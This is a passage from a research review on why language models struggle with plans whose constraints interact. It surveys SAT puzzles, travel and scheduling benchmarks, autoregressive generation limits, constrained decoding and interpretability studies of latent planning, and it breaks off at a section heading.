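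The types of constraint that models broke are also hard to interpret. GPT-5.2 allowed enough time to reach activities in 75% of tasks, but made visits long enough in only 50% and chose valid entry times in 34%. Visit length and entry time are local constraints, but failures on them could still come from coupling, because a model may shorten a visit when the next appointment is too close. In one example, a traveller asked for an in-depth museum tour, which needed at least four hours, and the model scheduled two. The itinerary alone doesn't show whether the model ran out of time or overlooked the request.

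### Logic puzzles that get harder, then easier

In one well-studied family of puzzles, adding constraints eventually makes the problem easier for a solver. Each puzzle, called a *3-SAT* formula, has variables that can be true or false and constraints called *clauses*. Each clause lists three conditions, at least one of which must hold. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) presents each clause as the preferences of one person in a group ordering food together. For example, Ada likes pie and dislikes burgers and ravioli, so she will accept any order that includes pie, leaves out burgers or leaves out ravioli. The model has to find an order that everyone accepts or report that none exists.

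A random puzzle's difficulty depends on the number of clauses per variable. With few clauses, the puzzle usually has many solutions, and a solver quickly finds one. With many clauses, it usually has no solution, and the solver quickly runs into a contradiction. At about 4.27 clauses per variable, large random puzzles switch from almost always solvable to almost always impossible. Solvers need the most time near this switch, which is called a *phase transition*.

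Hazra and colleagues found that accuracy dipped near the threshold and then recovered as clauses were added, as would be expected if models struggle when a puzzle requires a long search. If only the number of constraints mattered, accuracy should have kept falling. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did well on either side of the threshold but fell to about 10% near it. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, also got worse there, but it still did better on the hard puzzles than the other models did on the easy ones.

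The recovery may not reflect any reasoning, though. Nearly every puzzle well above the threshold is unsolvable, so a model can do well by assuming that a long list of clauses has no solution, as Hazra and colleagues acknowledge. Most of the models also did better on puzzles with more solutions, both near the threshold and away from it. The puzzles were small, with at most ten variables.

The recovery did not occur on larger puzzles in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026), which tested 12 models on random puzzles with 75 variables. None of the models showed the pattern that solvers show. Most called almost every puzzle solvable, so their accuracy was high below the threshold and close to zero above it. The two studies found opposite results for puzzles with the most clauses, but differences in how the models guessed could explain both.

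To prevent guessing from inflating the scores, Zhang and colleagues then created pairs of nearly identical puzzles. They made an impossible puzzle solvable by changing or removing a small part of one clause, or the whole clause. A model had to judge both puzzles correctly to get credit for the pair. GPT-5 got 79% of pairs right with 25 variables and 35% with 50, although only about a fifth of its runs at that size finished. Models without reasoning training mostly got less than 20% right with 25 or more variables.

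The paired puzzles differ by at most one clause, so a model can't tell them apart by counting clauses. GPT-5's score on smaller pairs therefore suggests that it could work out how the clauses interact. But the drop in its score on larger pairs doesn't show whether the number of clauses or their interdependence caused the failures. The puzzles had 3.5 to 4 clauses per variable, so doubling the variables from 25 to 50 also raised the number of clauses from at most 100 to at least 175.

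GPT-5 did well on *2-SAT* puzzles even with 50 variables. Each clause in these puzzles has two options instead of three, and computer scientists know a fast method for solving them. But random 2-SAT puzzles become impossible at about one clause per variable, so these puzzles probably differed from the three-option ones in length as well as structure, with far fewer clauses for the same number of variables.

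### The same number of clauses with different connections

*Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (Verma, 2026) comes closer to a clean test by building puzzles from networks. Each link in a network is a variable that can be on or off, and each node requires an odd or even number of its links to be on. Each link that is on counts toward two nodes, so the node totals always add up to an even number. Verma set the requirements so that the totals would have to add up to an odd number, which makes every puzzle impossible.

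Some of the networks were ladders, with two rails joined by rungs. Others were *expanders*, in which every part has many links to the rest. Both kinds gave puzzles with nearly the same number of clauses per variable, about 2.7. A solver can work along a ladder from one end to the other, but in an expander each choice soon affects the whole puzzle. On puzzles with about 60 variables, the solver Glucose ran into 51 times as many conflicts, on average, for expanders as for ladders.

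If coupling makes puzzles harder for language models in the same way, the models should do better on the ladders. The table shows how often each model correctly called the puzzles impossible.

| Model | Expander | Ladder | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18% | 38% | +20 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 53% | 22% | −32 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30% | 47% | +17 |

The results don't fit either simple explanation. Coupling should have made all three differences positive, and if only the number of clauses mattered, all three should have been close to zero. The average difference was only 1.7 points because large differences in opposite directions partly canceled out. The difference for Mistral Large 3 could be due to chance, but the other two are unlikely to be.

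The models may have been responding to how the puzzles looked. Since every puzzle in both groups was impossible, a model could improve its score just by answering "impossible" more often. Verma also tested pigeonhole puzzles, which are impossible because each pigeon needs its own hole and there is one pigeon too many. Llama 3.3 got all five right in their standard form. When Verma renamed the variables and shuffled the clauses, which leaves the logic unchanged, its accuracy fell to 6.7%. Llama 4 got almost all of them wrong in either form. Five puzzles are a small sample, but renaming and shuffling had a much larger effect on Llama 3.3 than changing the network did.

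The comparison of networks is also limited because the models' puzzles had only 12 to 30 variables. With up to 24 variables, Glucose ran into three to four times as many conflicts on expanders as on ladders, a much weaker contrast than at 60 variables. On larger puzzles, the models got so few answers right that a comparison would have shown little.

More importantly, none of the three models was a frontier reasoning model. Verma ran one reasoning model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, but only to compare how much text it wrote for each kind of puzzle. It wrote more for the ladders than for the expanders in one test, but the difference was not statistically significant in another. A second reasoning model, gpt-oss-120b, gave no verdict on 78% of the puzzles, so Verma left it out of the main results.

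The study is therefore good evidence that a problem's difficulty for a solver doesn't predict its difficulty for these models, but much weaker evidence about models that search through options before answering. Verma also describes an earlier study by Jiang and Cai that found large differences between networks with the same number of clauses, but the number of variables and the length of the puzzles also varied in that study.

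### Predicting failures from the constraint graph

If the connections between constraints cause failures, they should help predict which problems a model will get wrong. *CIRCE Divines LLM Task Complexity from Constraint Structure* (Hong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,400 logic, mathematics and optimisation problems from seven benchmarks. A language model listed each problem's variables and constraints, and a program turned the list into a constraint graph. The researchers then trained a predictor to estimate from the graph how often each of four models, including GPT-6 Luna and Qwen3.8-27B, would answer correctly.

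They scored predictions by *AUROC*, the chance that a predictor gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing scores 0.5. Predictions from the graphs scored 0.727, compared with 0.691 for the best alternative, which used GPT-6 Sol's ratings of how much each problem demanded of 18 abilities. A predictor that used only a numerical summary of the problem's text scored about 0.61.

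A constraint graph also shows how large a problem is, so this result alone doesn't show that connections matter. A simpler version of the predictor used 41 statistics about each graph and scored 0.703. About half of them are counts, such as the number of constraints or the number of times "and" appears. The rest describe connections, such as how many constraints involve the same variable. Hong and colleagues added the statistics one at a time and found that predictions generally improved, but they don't report which ones helped. They also didn't test the counts and the connection statistics separately, so we can't tell from their experiments which group contributed more to the predictions.

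The difference in AUROC between 0.703 and 0.727 is indirect evidence that connections between constraints matter. The better predictor used a graph neural network, which combines information from neighbouring points and can pick up arrangements that the statistics miss. The gain was largest on puzzles about ordering people or objects, where AUROC rose from 0.670 to 0.765. On a set of optimisation problems that included the knapsack problem, it rose only from 0.808 to 0.813. These problems are closer to budget planning, and the arrangement of their constraints seems to have added little beyond the statistics.

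One pair of ordering puzzles comes close to the clean test. Both have the same seven golfers and the same six clues:

- Amy finished last, Ana third-to-last and Eve third.
- Eli finished above Dan, Dan above Ada, and Ada above Mel.

The question in one puzzle is who finished last, and in the other it is who finished second-to-last. The first clue gives the answer to the first question. The second requires combining all the clues, because the four golfers without a stated position must take places 1, 2, 4 and 6 in order, which puts Mel second-to-last. With thinking off, Qwen3.5-9B answered the first question correctly in ten out of ten attempts but never answered the second correctly.

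Of the 41 statistics, 40 were identical for the two puzzles, so the number of constraints in a problem can be a poor guide to how many the model has to combine. However, Hong and colleagues picked this pair as an illustration, and the model was small and had to answer without thinking first.

### Building a plan and recognising an impossible one

A model that loses track of constraints can be expected both to build bad plans and to miss when no plan is possible. *BANGLAPLAN* (Masud, Alam and Islam, 2026) measured these two failures separately, using 1,000 planning problems written in Bangla, 256 of them impossible. In one problem, a student needs ten minutes to print an exam card at a shop that opens at 8:00, then 25 minutes to reach the exam. The student can arrive in time if the gate closes at 8:45, but not if it closes at 8:30.

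The researchers rated difficulty by counting the constraints and facts needed to solve a problem. Easy problems have up to 10, and hard problems have more than 20. The table shows how Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy changed from easy to hard problems.

| Setting | Correct plans | Impossible requests recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking on | 91.6% → 59.6% | 96.0% → 90.3% |
| Thinking off | 37.2% → 7.4% | 54.0% → 67.0% |

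GPT-6 Luna's share of correct plans similarly fell from 96.0% to 69.0%. Masud and colleagues suggest that building a plan under more interacting constraints is harder than recognising that none exists. But the number of constraints could also explain the difference, because a plan has to satisfy all of them, while a single conflict makes a request impossible. The researchers created each impossible problem by changing one limit. To count as correct, a plan also had to be the best available, with ties settled by a stated rule.

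With thinking off, the improvement at recognising impossible requests is probably not a gain in ability. Qwen3.5-27B called nearly half of all the problems impossible, including 41% of the solvable ones. A model that calls hard problems impossible more often will label more of the impossible ones correctly by chance.

The benchmark's difficulty rating doesn't measure how interdependent the constraints are, so the benchmark can't separate the effect of interdependence from the effect of the number of constraints. With thinking on, Qwen3.5-27B got 99.0% of classification problems right but only 68.6% of schedules, whose parts have to fit together. But a schedule also requires a longer answer, with more places to make a mistake.

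The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, got 98.7% of all the problems right, even with its reasoning effort set to low. Only two of its six wrong plans broke a hard constraint. Masud and colleagues found that three of the others were as good as the correct plan but failed a tie-breaking rule. A current frontier model can therefore handle more than 20 constraints and facts when the prompt contains all the information it needs.

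### The same constraints in a different order

Another approach is to keep the number of constraints fixed and change when the model learns about each one. *Flex-TravelPlanner* (Oh, Kim and Oh, 2025) did this with 120 trip requests and two older models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Each request had one global constraint, the total budget, and one to three local ones, such as a hotel that allows pets. The models received all the flight, hotel and restaurant details with the request, so they didn't have to search for them.

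When GPT-4o saw all the constraints at once, it met 66% of the local ones but stayed within budget only 52% of the time. Llama showed a similar gap. This fits the idea that constraints on several choices are harder to meet, but a budget also requires arithmetic, which a pet policy doesn't. Because the budget is the only kind of global constraint, the comparison can't separate the effect of arithmetic from the effect of constraining several choices together.

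The order of the constraints gives better evidence. In some conversations, the models first made a plan and then learned of one more constraint. GPT-4o stayed within budget 63% of the time when the budget was added last, but only 47% when a local constraint was. It met 62% of the local constraints either way. The final list of constraints was the same in both cases, so their number can't explain the difference.

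A likely explanation is that the model swapped a hotel to satisfy the new rule without checking how the swap changed the total. Oh and colleagues found that plans that had met the budget often broke it after a local constraint was added, more often than the reverse. A model that pays more attention to the latest message would also do better on the budget when the budget comes last. That should also have helped the local constraints when one of them came last, but it didn't. However, most requests had several local constraints, so a small improvement on the newest one could be hard to see in the average.

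### How strong is the case for each explanation?

The best argument that the number of constraints explains failures is that adding constraints increases failures even without coupling. In WorldTravel, the number of hard constraints also predicts failure much better than the number of fixed appointments does, and in Verma's networks, tighter connections don't consistently worsen performance. Attributing a particular failure to coupling therefore requires showing that the number of constraints alone wouldn't have caused it.

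The best argument that interdependence itself causes failures comes from cases where the number of constraints stays the same but the results still change a lot, as with the golfers and the late changes to travel plans. In both, the model has to work out how one fact or choice affects another. The evidence is direct, but it comes from one pair of puzzles and two old models.

Comparing results with the formula for independent constraints can't show whether interdependence causes extra failures, because interdependence can both make constraints harder to meet and make failures occur together. For example, one late museum visit may disrupt both lunch and the afternoon tour.

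On the WorldTravel benchmark, GPT-5.2 met 78% of the hard constraints on average. If failures were independent, 23% of its itineraries would be feasible for tasks with six hard constraints, and 4% for tasks with 13, the most in the benchmark. But 33% of its itineraries were feasible across all tasks, so its failures must have clustered in some itineraries, either because one mistake led to others or because some tasks were much harder for it than others.

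On this evidence, the number of constraints clearly matters but doesn't explain all the failures. Coupling probably adds to the failures of weaker models and of models that answer without thinking. We don't yet know whether it does so for current reasoning models, because none of these studies varied coupling and the number of constraints separately for such a model. To test this, a program could generate thousands of problems like the four meetings, with longer chains and loops, and check every answer.

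## Does generating text one token at a time force early commitment?

A language model generates text one token at a time, so if it starts a plan with "flight A", it writes that before it names a hotel. Some researchers argue that generating text this way makes language models poor planners in general. If they are right, better prompts or more training would only partly help, and a planning assistant would need a different kind of model.

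### What the chain rule allows

Autoregressive generation follows the chain rule of probability. For a text with tokens *x*₁ to *x*ₙ,

*P*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = *P*(*x*₁) × *P*(*x*₂ | *x*₁) × … × *P*(*x*ₙ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁).

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. The equation holds for any probability distribution over texts. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) explain in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that a model with the right next-token probabilities can therefore reproduce any distribution, including one that gives probability only to feasible plans.

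In the trip example, flight A has one feasible completion and flight B has two. A model that picks evenly among the three feasible plans has to choose flight A one time in three. After flight A it must always choose the far hotel, and after flight B it must choose each hotel half the time. Naming the flight first does no harm here, because the probability of each flight already reflects how many hotels are feasible with it.

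That first probability is the hard one to compute, because it depends on everything that could follow. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with the probability that a text will end in the word "love". Finding it exactly requires adding up the probabilities of all the texts that end that way, and their number grows exponentially with length. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) reports that exact calculation is "#P-hard" even for simple conditions on how a text ends. This means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check.

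When a budget is the only constraint, the dynamic programme described earlier can count feasible completions if it adds up the number of combinations instead of keeping the highest value. But for a schedule with many dependencies, calculating probabilities for the first token can amount to solving the whole problem. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves that there are easily checked constraints that no efficient autoregressive model can build exactly into its probabilities, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

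These results don't show that writing from left to right causes the difficulty, though, because a hard scheduling problem is hard in any order. Factoring is a better test of whether order matters. Suppose a program has to print a random number followed by its prime factors, such as "15 = 3 × 5". This is easy if the program picks the factors first and multiplies them. If it commits to a large number before choosing any factors, it has to factor that number, and there is no publicly known fast method for doing that.

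*Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this example by proving that a generator that can insert tokens anywhere can efficiently produce some texts that a left-to-right generator can't. The proof assumes, as most cryptography does, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. It applies to generators that produce only the finished text, with no working text. A reasoning model can get around the limit by writing the factors in its working text and then starting its answer with their product.

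### Do small errors add up?

The best-known argument against autoregressive models comes from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. The lecture slide deck *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024) gives each token a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, so an answer with *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is 1%, the probability of a correct answer is 37% for 100 tokens and 13% for 200. LeCun concluded that the problem was "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He was still calling these models "doomed" in September 2025, according to a report on a New York University seminar (PPC Land, 2025).

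This is the formula for independent constraints, with tokens in place of constraints. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out that it assumes a constant error rate and independent errors, as before, and also that the model never recovers from an error. Suppose a model goes off track at 1% of steps but, once off track, recovers at 10% of steps. Late in a long text, it would be on track about 91% of the time, whereas LeCun's formula gives a chance close to zero. Miranda proposes testing which description fits real systems that check their work, but reports no results.

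Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, question the assumption that every token is equally likely to be wrong. They estimate from earlier studies that only 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, and suggest a separate, higher error rate for these. An itinerary may run to hundreds of words, but only a few of them specify a flight or a hotel. If the number of such decisions stays fixed, a longer text need not be much less reliable. Arbuzov and colleagues have not fitted this error model to data.

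Their account still leaves room for early commitment, because they expect a model that gets one of the important tokens wrong to continue fluently and consistently with the mistake. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) also sketches a model in which each error raises the risk of later ones. An error rate that starts at 1% and grows by 5% per step would reach about 11% at the fiftieth step. This model has not been fitted to data either.

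In the $1,030 trip, choosing flight A ruins the plan at the first step for a traveller who must stay near the museum, even if the model makes no further mistakes. Accumulating errors are therefore a poor description of this failure.

### Revising a draft

A model can correct its earlier text but not delete it, so it matters whether it reasons before or after answering. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) gives a puzzle in which a pen and a pencil together cost $2.50, the pen costs $2 less than the pencil, and the model must state the pen's price before explaining its reasoning. If it starts with the tempting answer of 50 cents, the mistake is already in its answer. If it can reason first, it can try 50 cents, calculate that the pencil would then cost $2.50 and the total would be $3, and correct the price to 25 cents before answering.

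Language models can do much better when they write out a search. In *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them*, Sel, Jia and Jin (2025) compared prompting methods on the Game of 24, in which the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning and a vote over ten attempts, the model solved 9% of the puzzles. It solved 71% when the prompt included examples that reached dead ends and backtracked, and 70% when the examples included random wrong turns. The model wrote one token at a time in every case, so generation order can't explain why it did so badly with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

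*Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets a model erase text. The method splits the output into segments, deletes those where the model's next-token probabilities show high uncertainty, and generates them again. On problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 22.9% before training with this method and 43.3% after it. A standard reinforcement learning method without erasure raised the average to 37.5%, so erasing helped, but most of the improvement didn't require it.

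### What next-token training can fail to teach

Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that a model may never learn to choose the right first token, a more basic problem that the debate about accumulating errors misses. Standard training uses *teacher forcing*, in which the model predicts each token of a correct answer while seeing the correct tokens before it. This can make most of the answer too easy to predict.

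They demonstrate this with a simple puzzle. Several paths lead out from a central point, and the model has to write the one that reaches a given goal. Suppose the paths are 5→8→2→6 and 5→3→7→9, and the goal is 9. Once the model sees 5 and 3, it can find 7 by looking up the link that starts at 3, and then find 9 in the same way. Only the choice between 8 and 3 requires looking ahead. The model quickly learns the look-up, after which the tokens following 3 no longer teach it anything about how to reach the goal, and it has to learn the first choice from the 3 alone.

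Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several small models on 200,000 of these puzzles, including GPT-2 Large and Mamba, which has a different architecture. The models learned the training examples perfectly, but on new puzzles with *d* paths they were right about one time in *d*, no better than guessing. When given a random first step, they almost always followed that path to its end, even if it led away from the goal. This is like a travel agent picking a flight at random and then carefully finding a hotel to go with it.

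Writing the path backwards from the goal solved the problem, because each step then has only one possible continuation. The models still wrote one token at a time, so the failure came from the order of the answer and the way they were trained, not from autoregressive generation itself. Hiding the earlier correct tokens during training, so that the model had to work out the whole path from the puzzle, worked only on some of the easier puzzles. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) reports reliable success with a training objective that makes the model look both forwards and backwards along the sequence.

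Training on real travel plans could cause the same problem. A published itinerary lists a flight and a hotel but not the combinations the traveller rejected, so a model could learn to match hotels to flights without learning how to choose the flight. This is speculation, as is Bachmann and Nagarajan's similar suggestion about stories, in which an author has to invent the backstory before writing the conflict that precedes it in the text. Their models also could not write out any reasoning before answering. A model that could first write the path backwards as working text would have the information it needs to choose the first step.

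### Filters that check only the next step

Developers can make a model follow rules by blocking certain tokens as it writes. Many of these filters check only the format, such as whether the output names a real flight. They would allow flight A for a traveller who must stay near the museum, even though no feasible plan for that traveller includes it.

A better filter blocks every choice that has no feasible completion. This prevents dead ends but can still distort the result. Suppose that, without a filter, a model picks flight A 80% of the time. After flight A, it picks the near hotel 90% of the time, and after flight B, it picks each hotel equally often. The last column shows the relative probabilities that the unfiltered model gives the feasible plans.

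| Plan | No filter | Dead ends blocked | Model's preferences among feasible plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and near | 72% | 0% | 0% |
| A and far | 8% | 80% | 28.6% |
| B and near | 10% | 10% | 35.7% |
| B and far | 10% | 10% | 35.7% |

The filter allows flight A because one feasible plan contains it, then forces the model to take the far hotel, which the model would rarely have chosen with that flight. As a result, the model's least likely feasible plan becomes by far the most common. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* concludes that constrained generation typically has this kind of bias and also misses some valid solutions.

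The remedy is to multiply each option's probability by the chance that the finished plan will be feasible. That chance is 10% after flight A and 100% after flight B, so the weights are 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. Flight A then has the correct share, 0.08 / 0.28 = 28.6%.

This chance is too hard to calculate exactly for real texts, so *Meta-Ctrl* (Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) estimates it with a simpler statistical model. The researchers tested their method on plans for 100 household tasks. Llama 3.1 8B completed none of the tasks, either by itself or when the method enforced only the format. When the method also enforced rules about the actions, such as opening the dishwasher before putting dishes in, the model completed 47% of the tasks. The share of plans that could be carried out rose from 1% to 100%.

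The action rules also contained information that the format rules lacked, including the goal and what each action requires, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from looking ahead. Every plan could be carried out, but more than half still failed.

### Planning inside the network

A model might also plan how a sentence will end without writing the plan down. Rhyming couplets are a convenient test because the second line has to make sense and rhyme with the first. Anthropic initially guessed that its model Claude wrote such lines word by word, without much forethought.

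In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku considered the end of a line of poetry before it committed to the beginning. They gave the model a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". Before the model wrote the first word of the next line, its internal activity represented two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". It normally ended the line with "like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the activity for "rabbit", it ended the line with "a powerful habit" instead.

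Not every model appears to plan its rhymes ahead. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) looked for internal features that represent a later token. They counted a feature as evidence of planning only if suppressing it removed that later token and also changed the next token and at least one in between. Gemma-2-2B completed the same couplet with "a crunchy habit", but the researchers found no sign that it had planned the rhyme.

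They also examined 60 programming tasks that Gemma had solved. Gemma planned in 13 and improvised in 11, and the researchers could not classify the other 36. In one task, Gemma wrote a comma inside a sorting command because it planned to specify which item to sort by. When the researchers suppressed that plan, it closed the bracket instead and the program failed. Planning also went wrong in another task, where the version of Gemma without instruction training planned towards two formulas at once and wrote the wrong one. It wrote the right one when the researchers suppressed the plan for the wrong one.

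Planning seems to increase with model size. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) studied Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. For example, models that planned would write "an" instead of "a" because they were about to write "accountant". On couplets, the models often chose a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports implicit planning in 23 open models, the smallest with 1 billion parameters. It looked for a rhyming sound instead of one particular word, which may be why it found planning in such small models.

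A model's early plans may also be its least reliable. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) argue that a model is less certain how to continue someone else's text than its own, so it starts with a general expectation and adjusts as its own text accumulates. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a list of 64 numbers drawn from a distribution and asked it to continue. When the distribution's average was 10, the model's first number averaged −1.9, but later ones moved close to 10. When it continued from its own numbers instead, the first new number averaged 9.4. Qwen 2.5 7B showed a similar but usually smaller bias.

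In another experiment, Yan and colleagues tried to predict upcoming numbers from the models' internal activity, and the predictions fitted better as the sequences grew longer. They interpret this as planning becoming stronger. But they had only 69 sequences per model and thousands of internal measurements, so a close fit could be partly accidental. They also had the models always choose the most likely token, which can make a model repeat itself and therefore easier to predict.

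If plans start out biased, the consequences depend on the task. A bad first flight can rule out the hotel the traveller needs, but the later numbers in a sequence can still be right after a bad first one. The experiments used only number sequences, and Yan and colleagues say ordinary text still needs testing. The studies of rhymes and code looked for only one upcoming word at a time, so they don't show whether a model can internally weigh a flight and a hotel against a shared budget.

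### Filling in the plan in any order

The kind of *diffusion language model* tested here starts with every position in the answer blank and fills the positions in over many rounds, in any order. This should help with a puzzle such as Sudoku, because a left-to-right model has to fill the top-left cell first, even if another cell has only one possible digit.

But these models often fill several positions in the same round, and those choices can conflict. Suppose a model should pick each of the three feasible trips equally often. One trip includes flight A and a different one includes the near hotel, so flight A and the near hotel should each appear a third of the time, but never together. If the model chooses the flight and the hotel independently in the same round, each with the correct probability, it will combine flight A with the near hotel one time in nine. Filling one position per round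 would avoid this, but it would take much longer.

In *Think First, Diffuse Fast*, St Sauver (2026) calls this a coordination problem and compares the diffusion model LLaDA-8B with Llama 3.1 8B, an autoregressive model of the same size. LLaDA generated answers of up to 256 tokens in 64 rounds, about four tokens per round. Both models solved 19.1% of Countdown puzzles, which involve combining three numbers to reach a target. On grade-school mathematics problems, LLaDA scored 75.6% and Llama 82.0%.

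LLaDA also did badly on Sudoku, even on a small 4×4 grid. It solved 11.6% of the puzzles with a 128-token limit and 6.9% with a 256-token limit, so being able to fill cells in any order was not enough to solve most of them. St Sauver gives no Sudoku score for Llama, so we can't tell which model is better. The two models also differ in more than the order in which they generate tokens, so their tie on Countdown is only a rough comparison.

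St Sauver then added a short plan written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, an autoregressive model, to each prompt. Both models' scores on Countdown rose to 31.2%, and on the mathematics problems LLaDA nearly caught up with Llama, at 87.2% against 87.7%. The plans hardly helped on Sudoku and sometimes made the results worse. St Sauver's explanation is that a short text can't easily describe how the digits in rows, columns and boxes restrict each other.

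## Which features of tools, prompts and context push agents to choose separately?

An agent that picks a flight and then a hotel may do so for reasons outside the network, since a model that writes one token at a time can still compare whole plans before it answers. The agent's tools may list flights and hotels separately, its instructions may set an order, or the budget may have little influence by the time it chooses a hotel. All three explanations are plausible, but researchers have tested only some of them.

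### Tools that return one kind of item

When search tools list flights and hotels separately, as TREK's do, an agent could easily settle on a flight before it searches for hotels. Researchers could test whether the tools cause this by giving the same model the same data once as separate lists and once as a list of flight and hotel pairs with their total cost. None of the travel and shopping studies described so far made this comparison.

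Indirect evidence suggests that searching separately is not the main problem. GPT-5.2 did no better on WorldTravel when it received the relevant times in advance, and GPT-4o often broke the budget in Flex-TravelPlanner, where it didn't have to search at all. But neither test supplied the total price of each combination. A model that receives ten flights and ten hotels in one message still has to work out 100 sums to compare every pair, so a tool that returned whole trips might help. The effect of single-item tools is plausible but untested.

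### Tasks that fix the order

Some environments require the agent to build its plan one action at a time. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) turned TravelPlanner into such an environment, where the agent picks each action from a fixed list. Three small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) solved none of the tasks with prompting alone. After training on example solutions, they solved 17% to 19%.

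In a second kind of training, the model tried alternative actions at each step of an example, saw what each one led to, and wrote an explanation of why the example's action was better. Training on these explanations raised success to about 32% for all three models. The agents still had to choose one action at a time, so the interface can't have caused all of their earlier failures.

The comparisons themselves seem to matter, not just the practice in writing reasons. On the shopping benchmark WebShop, an 8-billion-parameter model solved 47.3% of tasks after training on examples. Adding explanations written without trying the alternatives lowered this to 25.0%, while explanations based on alternatives the model had tried raised it to 58.2%. Zhang and colleagues ran this test on WebShop and a household benchmark, not on TravelPlanner. The method also compares actions at a single step, so it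 doesn't directly teach the model to compare whole trips.

In other tasks, choosing in order is the correct approach. *MemoryArena: Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes shopping tasks in which the agent buys one product in each of six sessions. Later products have to fit earlier ones, such as a stand that must be wide enough for a 75-inch television. Each session also has a selection rule, such as choosing the highest-rated compatible product, so only one answer is correct.

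The agent therefore has to remember what it bought, but it doesn't have to consider whether one purchase will leave a good option for the next. Someone buying a television and a stand together might accept a slightly worse television because a much better stand fits it. MemoryArena's group trips similarly start with one traveller's fixed itinerary, then add five to eight others, who may ask to join someone's dinner or stay in a better-rated hotel than another traveller.

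An agent trained on many tasks like these might learn to choose in order even when it doesn't have to. That is speculation, because MemoryArena tests memory and doesn't compare tasks that fix the order with tasks that leave it free.

### Prompts that ask for comparisons

*Neural Agent Compiler* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system whose prompt warns against one form of separate choice. When a user wants to buy as many wish-list products as a budget allows, the prompt tells the model to "compare alternatives rather than taking the first affordable prefix". An agent takes the first affordable prefix if it buys products in list order and stops at the first one it can't afford. With $100 and a list of products costing $60, $50, $30 and $20, it buys only the $60 product, although it could have bought the other three for exactly $100.

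If only the listed prices matter, buying the cheapest products first always gets the most products, so this request doesn't really need a comparison of every combination. Delivery fees, tax and discounts can make this method fail, and the prompt also includes an instruction to check the cart's total before ordering.

The system completed 276 of 417 tasks on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, compared with 191 for ReAct using the same model, Gemma 4 31B. The comparison doesn't show how much the budget hint helped, because the hint applies to only one kind of request and the prompt also contains advice on ratings, payment cards and other matters. The system also chooses whether to act at once or wait for more information, and it allowed the model up to 1,024 tokens per response, while ReAct allowed 400.

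Other tasks provide better evidence that prompts can change how a model searches. Examples with dead ends and backtracking helped a great deal in the Game of 24, but just telling the model to plan first didn't help in Vasileva's writing tasks. Showing a model how to search may therefore work better than telling it to, though neither experiment involved a shared budget.

### Constraints with little influence on the plan

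In a 2024 attribution study, Xie and colleagues blanked out parts of the input to measure how much models use the stated constraints. On a scale where 100 meant that a part of the input dominated the plan, constraints scored below 25 for every model they tested. In TravelPlanner, cuisine was the only attribute with more than a minimal influence on Llama 3.1 70B's choices.

A model can take the constraints into account and still score low. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, removing the rules from the prompt cut Llama 3.1 70B's success rate from 38.8% to 9.8%. The same change raised the much weaker Qwen2-7B's rate from 2.4% to 3.6%.

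The study also doesn't test whether models compare combinations. In TravelPlanner, the researchers blanked out the attributes of items the model had chosen, but a planner that compares whole trips also depends on the prices of the items it rejects. A high score for price wouldn't show joint choice either, because an agent that always picks the cheapest hotel also relies heavily on price.

Reminding the models of the rules raised the share of fully correct TravelPlanner plans by only 2.2 percentage points on average. GPT-4o's share rose from 7.8% to 8.3%, but the share of its plans that met all the user's hard constraints fell from 31.1% to 27.2%. Some reminders advised picking cheap items. This advice can keep a plan within budget, but it encourages the model to judge each item separately.

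Later results are similar, since Liu and colleagues' reminders reduced broken constraints but did little to improve most models' overall success. The experiments therefore support fading constraints as one cause of broken rules, but they don't show that fading makes agents choose separately. Fading also seems to matter less for the strongest models, since GPT-5.6 rarely broke the budget in TREK. Some multi-agent designs try to prevent fading by giving each agent a shorter context.

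### Committing before the facts are known

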